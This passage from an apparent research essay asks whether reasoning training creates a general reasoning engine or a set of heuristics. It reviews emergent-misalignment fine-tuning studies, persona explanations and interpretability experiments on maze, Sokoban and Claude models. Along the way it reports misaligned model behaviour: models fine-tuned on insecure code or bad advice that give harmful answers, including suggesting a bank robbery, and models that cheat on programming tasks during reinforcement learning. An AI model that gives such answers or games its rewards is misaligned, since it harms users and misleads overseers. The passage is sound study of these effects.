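| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-32B behaved considerably worse without losing capability, as we would expect if values are general but separate from competence. Ministral, the model with the largest shift in conduct, also lost the most capability. The correlation between the change in conduct and the change in capability is −0.66 across all eight models, but only −0.24 without Ministral. Qwen3.8-27B adds no evidence, because its conduct hardly changed. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning method may have missed much of that model's unusual architecture.

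The large falls in coherence complicate this picture, because a model that answers test questions correctly but rambles in conversation has lost some competence. But the change in conduct probably did not cause the loss. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues (2025) in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned responses 40% of the time while 99% of its responses were coherent.

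Domingues and colleagues switched off the reasoning mode in the four models that had one, which is a more serious limitation for the present question. Their results show that a model can keep its ability to solve short problems while its conduct changes, but they don't cover the long chains of thought that reasoning training develops.

Jagadeesh and colleagues did measure capability in models fresh from reinforcement learning. The trait-trained model scored higher than the baseline on all four tests:

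| Test | Baseline (%) | Trait-trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5 | 76.2 |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 71.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4 | 30.5 |
| Instruction following | 16.4 | 17.6 |

They present these results as evidence that the training did no harm. But the improvements in science and software engineering were statistically significant, and a rise in capability counts as joint movement, as a fall would. If values and skills were entirely separate, replacing 5% of the ordinary data with lessons in good conduct should not have made the model better at fixing software.

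Some habits may improve both conduct and capability. Checking a claim before stating it is honest, and it also prevents mistakes. A model that cheats less on programming tasks may solve more of them. We would expect this overlap if the heuristics hypothesis were true, so the result is modest evidence for coupling. The evidence would be stronger if the capability comparison included the model rewarded for helpfulness in the same conversations. Without that model, the gains could come from practice with difficult conversations or chance differences between training runs rather than better conduct.

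### Whether training changed only a persona

Wang and colleagues suggest that these experiments changed which character the model plays. Pretraining on text by and about many kinds of people teaches a model to imitate many kinds of characters, some of them malicious. Training on bad advice makes the model more likely to play a malicious character, because such a character would give bad advice, and the model then also behaves like that character in other ways.

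The reinforcement learning experiment on o3-mini supports this explanation. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, yet training on rewards changed the model's behavior broadly, so the change probably drew on something the model already contained. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) and *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reach similar conclusions from models' internal activity.

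The misconduct is also easy to reverse. When Wang and colleagues trained the GPT-4o model they had fine-tuned on insecure code on fewer than 150 examples of secure code, its rate of misaligned responses fell to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, although the original fine-tuning had nothing to do with health. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) likewise found that most kinds of aligned data worked, whether or not they were related to the data that had caused the misconduct. Since so few examples could hardly have rebuilt a model's skills, they plausibly switched it back to a character it could already produce.

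If this explanation is right, the studies are much weaker evidence about reasoning than they first appear. A malicious character and a helpful one could share a goal-agnostic engine or, just as easily, a large stock of mathematical habits. Grade-school mathematics also has the same objective, getting the right answer, before and after the training. Stable scores therefore show that competence is separable from general good or bad conduct, but both the engine hypothesis and the heuristics hypothesis are consistent with that, and the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1.

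Evidence for the engine would have to show that the retrained model pursues its new objective as skilfully as it pursued the old one. None of these studies measured how skilfully the misaligned models pursued harmful ends. One of Wang and colleagues' models advised a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank, but giving that advice requires very little planning, even if it requires a harmful objective.

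The persona explanation may apply only to light training. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, a forum post, argues that weak reinforcement learning may select among existing characters, while strong reinforcement learning develops whatever strategies earn reward, including some that no human character would use. Its main evidence is that chains of thought can become harder to read under strong reinforcement learning. The post reports no experiment and does not say at what point the shift would occur.

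If the post is right, values that a model acquires during long training on mathematics and code could be harder to separate from its skills than a character that a few thousand examples of bad advice can bring out. Anthropic's study comes closest to that situation because its models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, so capability scores from before and after would be especially informative there.

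## Evidence from inside the networks

When a model fails at a new objective, its answers alone don't show whether it lacked the skill or set up the problem wrongly. Researchers who can read and edit a network's internal activity can avoid this ambiguity by changing the goal directly and leaving everything else unchanged.

The engine hypothesis predicts that a network contains a component shared by many tasks and a separate representation of the goal. Replacing that representation with another should make the network pursue the new goal as skilfully as the old one. The heuristics hypothesis predicts many task-specific parts. Removing one should harm only the tasks that use it, and no single replacement should redirect the whole network.

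Removing parts of the network is the weaker test, because some parts, such as those that read the input or check results, would be shared under either hypothesis. Replacing the goal is more informative, provided the new goal differs in kind from those in training. For example, a network that had only learned to walk towards a destination would still succeed if only the destination changed.

### Editing the goals and plans of small agents

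Researchers have come closest to running this test on small game-playing networks. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that others had trained to find cheese in a maze. Alex Turner, who helped develop shard theory, supervised the project. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

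In about 5,200 mazes where the two routes diverged, the network reached the cheese 71% of the time. Three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted its choice 82% of the time. The network therefore seems to have two goals that depend on the situation, as shard theory would suggest.

Of the 128 channels about halfway through the network, 11 track the location of the cheese. Each channel is a grid of 16 by 16 numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. When Mini and colleagues set one of these numbers to a high value, the network often went to the matching place instead of the real cheese. This is a small version of Wentworth's proposal to retarget a network's search.

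The edits only partly redirected the network. Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and tried to send the network to every open square, scoring each attempt by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct steps. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. If every step had a probability of 0.695, the network would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 3% of the time, although it could recover from some mistakes. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. The edits worked less well for squares farther from the route to the top right corner.

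All the new goals were also places in a maze, the kind of goal that training had rewarded. The edits may not even have changed the goal. When Mini and colleagues subtracted the internal activity associated with the cheese, the network usually behaved as though they had hidden the cheese. Editing a channel may similarly have given an unchanged cheese-finding routine a false location for the cheese. A habit of finding cheese needs the cheese's location as an input, so both hypotheses can explain the result.

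A network that plays Sokoban provides better evidence of search. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to predict from the agent's internal activity where it would later walk and which way it would push each box. Together, the predictions formed routes. The agent extended these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and it replaced some that turned out to be blocked. Its plans improved when the researchers made it wait five turns before moving.

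Bush and colleagues then edited the plans in levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally chose the short one. They marked the squares on the short route as ones the agent would never use, and marked the first step of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates, with the rates for random edits of similar strength in brackets.

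| Edited layer | Redirecting the agent's own path (%) | Redirecting a box (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 (33.7) | 56.2 (31.5) |
| 2 | 90.1 (29.8) | 72.7 (30.9) |
| 3 | 98.8 (27.8) | 80.6 (4.1) |

The edits specified only the start of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest. We would expect a search to respond to a new constraint this way, and the result counts against the idea that training produces only fixed reactions. But the edits changed only the agent's route. It was still pushing boxes onto targets, so the edits do not show whether the same search could serve a different objective, such as keeping every box off the targets.

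The architecture of both networks also preserves the layout of the grid in their internal activity. Language models have no such spatial layout, so any goal or plan in one would be harder to find.

### Arithmetic by partial rules

The clearest case for heuristics in language models comes from arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes models that solve sums with a "bag of heuristics", many partial rules that each narrow down the answer. It classifies individual neurons by the rules they implement. One neuron, for example, responds to results between 4 and 6 and to results that match the pattern 005, and it promotes the number 5 most strongly.

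Suppose a model that uses such rules has to add 38 and 19. One group of neurons makes answers between 50 and 59 more likely, and another makes answers ending in 7 more likely. Only 57 fits both, so the model gives the right answer although no part of it has carried out the addition. If we removed the second group, we would expect the model to get worse at sums whose answers end in 7 and stay about as good at the others.

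This is good evidence that a model can be competent in a narrow area without a general procedure, but much weaker evidence about how models organise longer problems. A person who has memorised that seven times eight is 56 may still be able to plan a proof, and a reasoning engine could similarly rely on partial rules for single steps.

A newer model seems to organise several steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, released by Anthropic in July 2026, describes Claude Opus 4.5 calculating (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out its working. The researchers read the model's activity layer by layer and found that the most prominent candidate was first 21, then 42, and finally 49, the answer. Edits to this activity confirmed that the model used the intermediate results at about the depths where they appeared. The model therefore carried out the steps in order,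 but it could still have used a bag of heuristics for each addition or multiplication.

### Switching on skills from pretraining

None of these studies shows what reasoning training adds to a language model. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the difference between a base model and its trained version. They sorted the sentences in the trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they found a direction in the base model's activity that made it produce that kind of step.

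The researchers then ran the two models together. Where both predicted the same next token, they used it. Where the predictions differed, they used the trained model's activity to determine which kind of step was needed and pushed the base model toward it. This is a stricter test than the earlier experiment that copied the trained model's tokens into the base model's response, because here the base model produced the text and the trained model supplied only the kind of step and the strength of the push.

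The following results are for four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, trained by reinforcement learning alone. Each entry gives the accuracy of the base model, the steered base model and the trained model.

| Parameters | GSM8K (%) | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 25.0 → 43.2 → 47.0 | 27.3 → 36.2 → 36.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 51.9 → 68.1 → 74.7 | 39.1 → 55.2 → 58.6 |
| 7 billion | 71.5 → 90.7 → 93.4 | 63.9 → 75.7 → 87.6 |
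| 32 billion | 69.5 → 95.5 → 97.2 | 61.1 → 81.8 → 95.8 |

Steering recovered about 76% of the gap on average across these tests and a third set of mathematics problems, although it affected only 5% to 12% of tokens. When Venhoff and colleagues replaced the directions with random ones, the base model did worse than with no steering.

The average combines different results for easy and hard problems. For the two larger models, steering recovered around 90% of the gap on grade-school problems but only 50% to 60% on MATH500. The rest of the gap could reflect skill that training added or the crudeness of the steering. The base models' scores are also suspicious, since the 32-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 7-billion-parameter one on both tests. Something other than a lack of skill probably lowered its scores, such as a failure to stop after answering, and part of the recovery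 may have come from correcting that.

Steering worked much less well for models that had learned from a larger model's written solutions. Venhoff and colleagues report an average recovery of 11% for these models, but that seems to include QwQ-32B, which was trained on demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning. Without it, the average is about 8%. QwQ-32B itself recovered only about 20%, so the result for pure reinforcement learning may not apply to models trained with a mixture of methods.

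Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has. But deciding what to do next is a large part of solving a problem. When they chose the category at random, recovery fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28% in the two models they tested. The trained model's choices therefore mattered a great deal, and an engine could be making them. The experiment shows that the base model could carry out the individual steps, but not whether training built the part that selects them.

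An experiment with very small updates makes it less likely that training built that part from scratch. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, froze a model's weights and trained only a few additional numbers. They changed each weight matrix W to

$$W'=W+U\Sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\right)V^{\top}$$

U, Σ and V describe the most important directions in the existing matrix, and each P_i is a fixed random matrix. Training can change only the numbers v_i, which many matrices share, so it must recombine directions that the model already uses.

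Reinforcement learning with 13 such numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Supervised training with 13 numbers reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that a demonstration forces a model to absorb many irrelevant details, while a pass-or-fail reward carries only a little information, all of it relevant.

The gain on GSM8K is uncertain, because another table in the same paper lists the untrained model at 88.2%, which would leave a gain of less than 4 points. The average across a wider set of six mathematics tests is more informative. It rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers, 53.2% with 196, and 55.2% when training could change all 7.6 billion parameters. Training 13 numbers therefore produced about two-thirds of the full gain.

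The effect was weaker in other models. Llama barely improved when Morris and colleagues trained fewer than five numbers, and Llama models generally needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to do equally well. Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. In a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, training 196 numbers produced only 29% of the gain from full training, although training 392 produced 70%.

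A 26-byte update could hardly contain a new method for solving mathematics problems, so most of the skill must have been in the model already. The model had also been through instruction training, so some of that skill may have come from there rather than from pretraining. Morris and colleagues suggest that the update may mainly change the model's style, for example by making its answers longer. Their result counts against the claim that reasoning training builds a reasoning engine, at least for problems like these. It does not rule out new skills on problems that a base model never solves, where Abdulsalam and colleagues found that training could produce new shortcuts.

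Neither study identifies the skills that training switched on. As with the gains in mathematics from chat training, those skills could be a general search or a stock of habits. Thirteen numbers could not adjust hundreds of habits separately, so under the heuristics hypothesis many habits would have to respond to a common control, perhaps a tendency to work carefully and at length. This constrains the hypothesis only modestly, and the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is probably close to 1. Both studies also tested only mathematics with known answers, so the objective never changed.

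### A workspace shared by many tasks

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which traced Opus 4.5's arithmetic, looks more directly for a component that many tasks share. It draws on a theory of the human brain in which specialised processes mostly work separately but can all read a small shared workspace. The paper explains that people can access some of their brain activity, such as a plan about where to go shopping, but not the activity that controls their posture.

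To look for something similar in Claude models, the researchers found a direction in the model's activity for each word in its vocabulary. Strengthening that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say the word then or later. These directions let them exchange one concept for another. If h is the model's activity at some point, the columns of V are the directions for the two concepts, and c holds the amount of each in h, the edited activity is

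$$h'=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big)$$

where σ swaps the two amounts. The rest of the activity stays the same.

One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" was not in the prompt or the answer, but its direction was active in the middle layers. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a similar unspoken intermediate step, swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

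Different tasks can also use the same representation. The same replacement of "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In a larger test with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such replacements worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, so the model may handle small numbers outside the workspace.

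Some tasks did not depend on the workspace. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its workspace. When asked to name an author who wrote in the language of the passage, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. When the workspace was suppressed, the model could still write fluently and make routine inferences, but its more complex internal reasoning was impaired.

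This result gives some support to the engine hypothesis, which predicted a shared component whose removal would harm many kinds of reasoning. But a workspace could be only a place where specialised parts exchange information. One part might look up capitals and another languages, and both could read the country's name from the workspace. The theory of the brain that inspired the study includes such specialists, and they fit easily with the heuristics hypothesis.

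Most of these exchanges changed the content of the reasoning but not its goal. After "China" replaced "France", the model still had to name a capital. The example closest to a change of goal comes from poetry. The model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "night", and its activity showed that it planned to end the second line with "fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light". The model had changed an earlier word to suit the new rhyme, as a search would. However, "morning light" is such a common phrase that an association between the two words could explain the change.

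In another example, the model had to choose between A and B after reading that its last choice had made it happy or sad. Its activity represented a strategy of either repeating the choice or switching, and exchanging these representations reversed its decision in both cases. But the prompt had already named both strategies and the answer was a single letter, so carrying out the new strategy took almost no skill. None of these exchanges gave the model a new objective that would be difficult to pursue.

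The experiments also concern silent reasoning in finished models, so they do not isolate the effect of training on long chains of thought. The researchers compared a base model with its finished version and found that later training had added the assistant's own reactions to the workspace, such as concern about a user's safety. This suggests that the workspace already existed in the base model. If so, reasoning training might change what a model puts into the workspace without having to build it.
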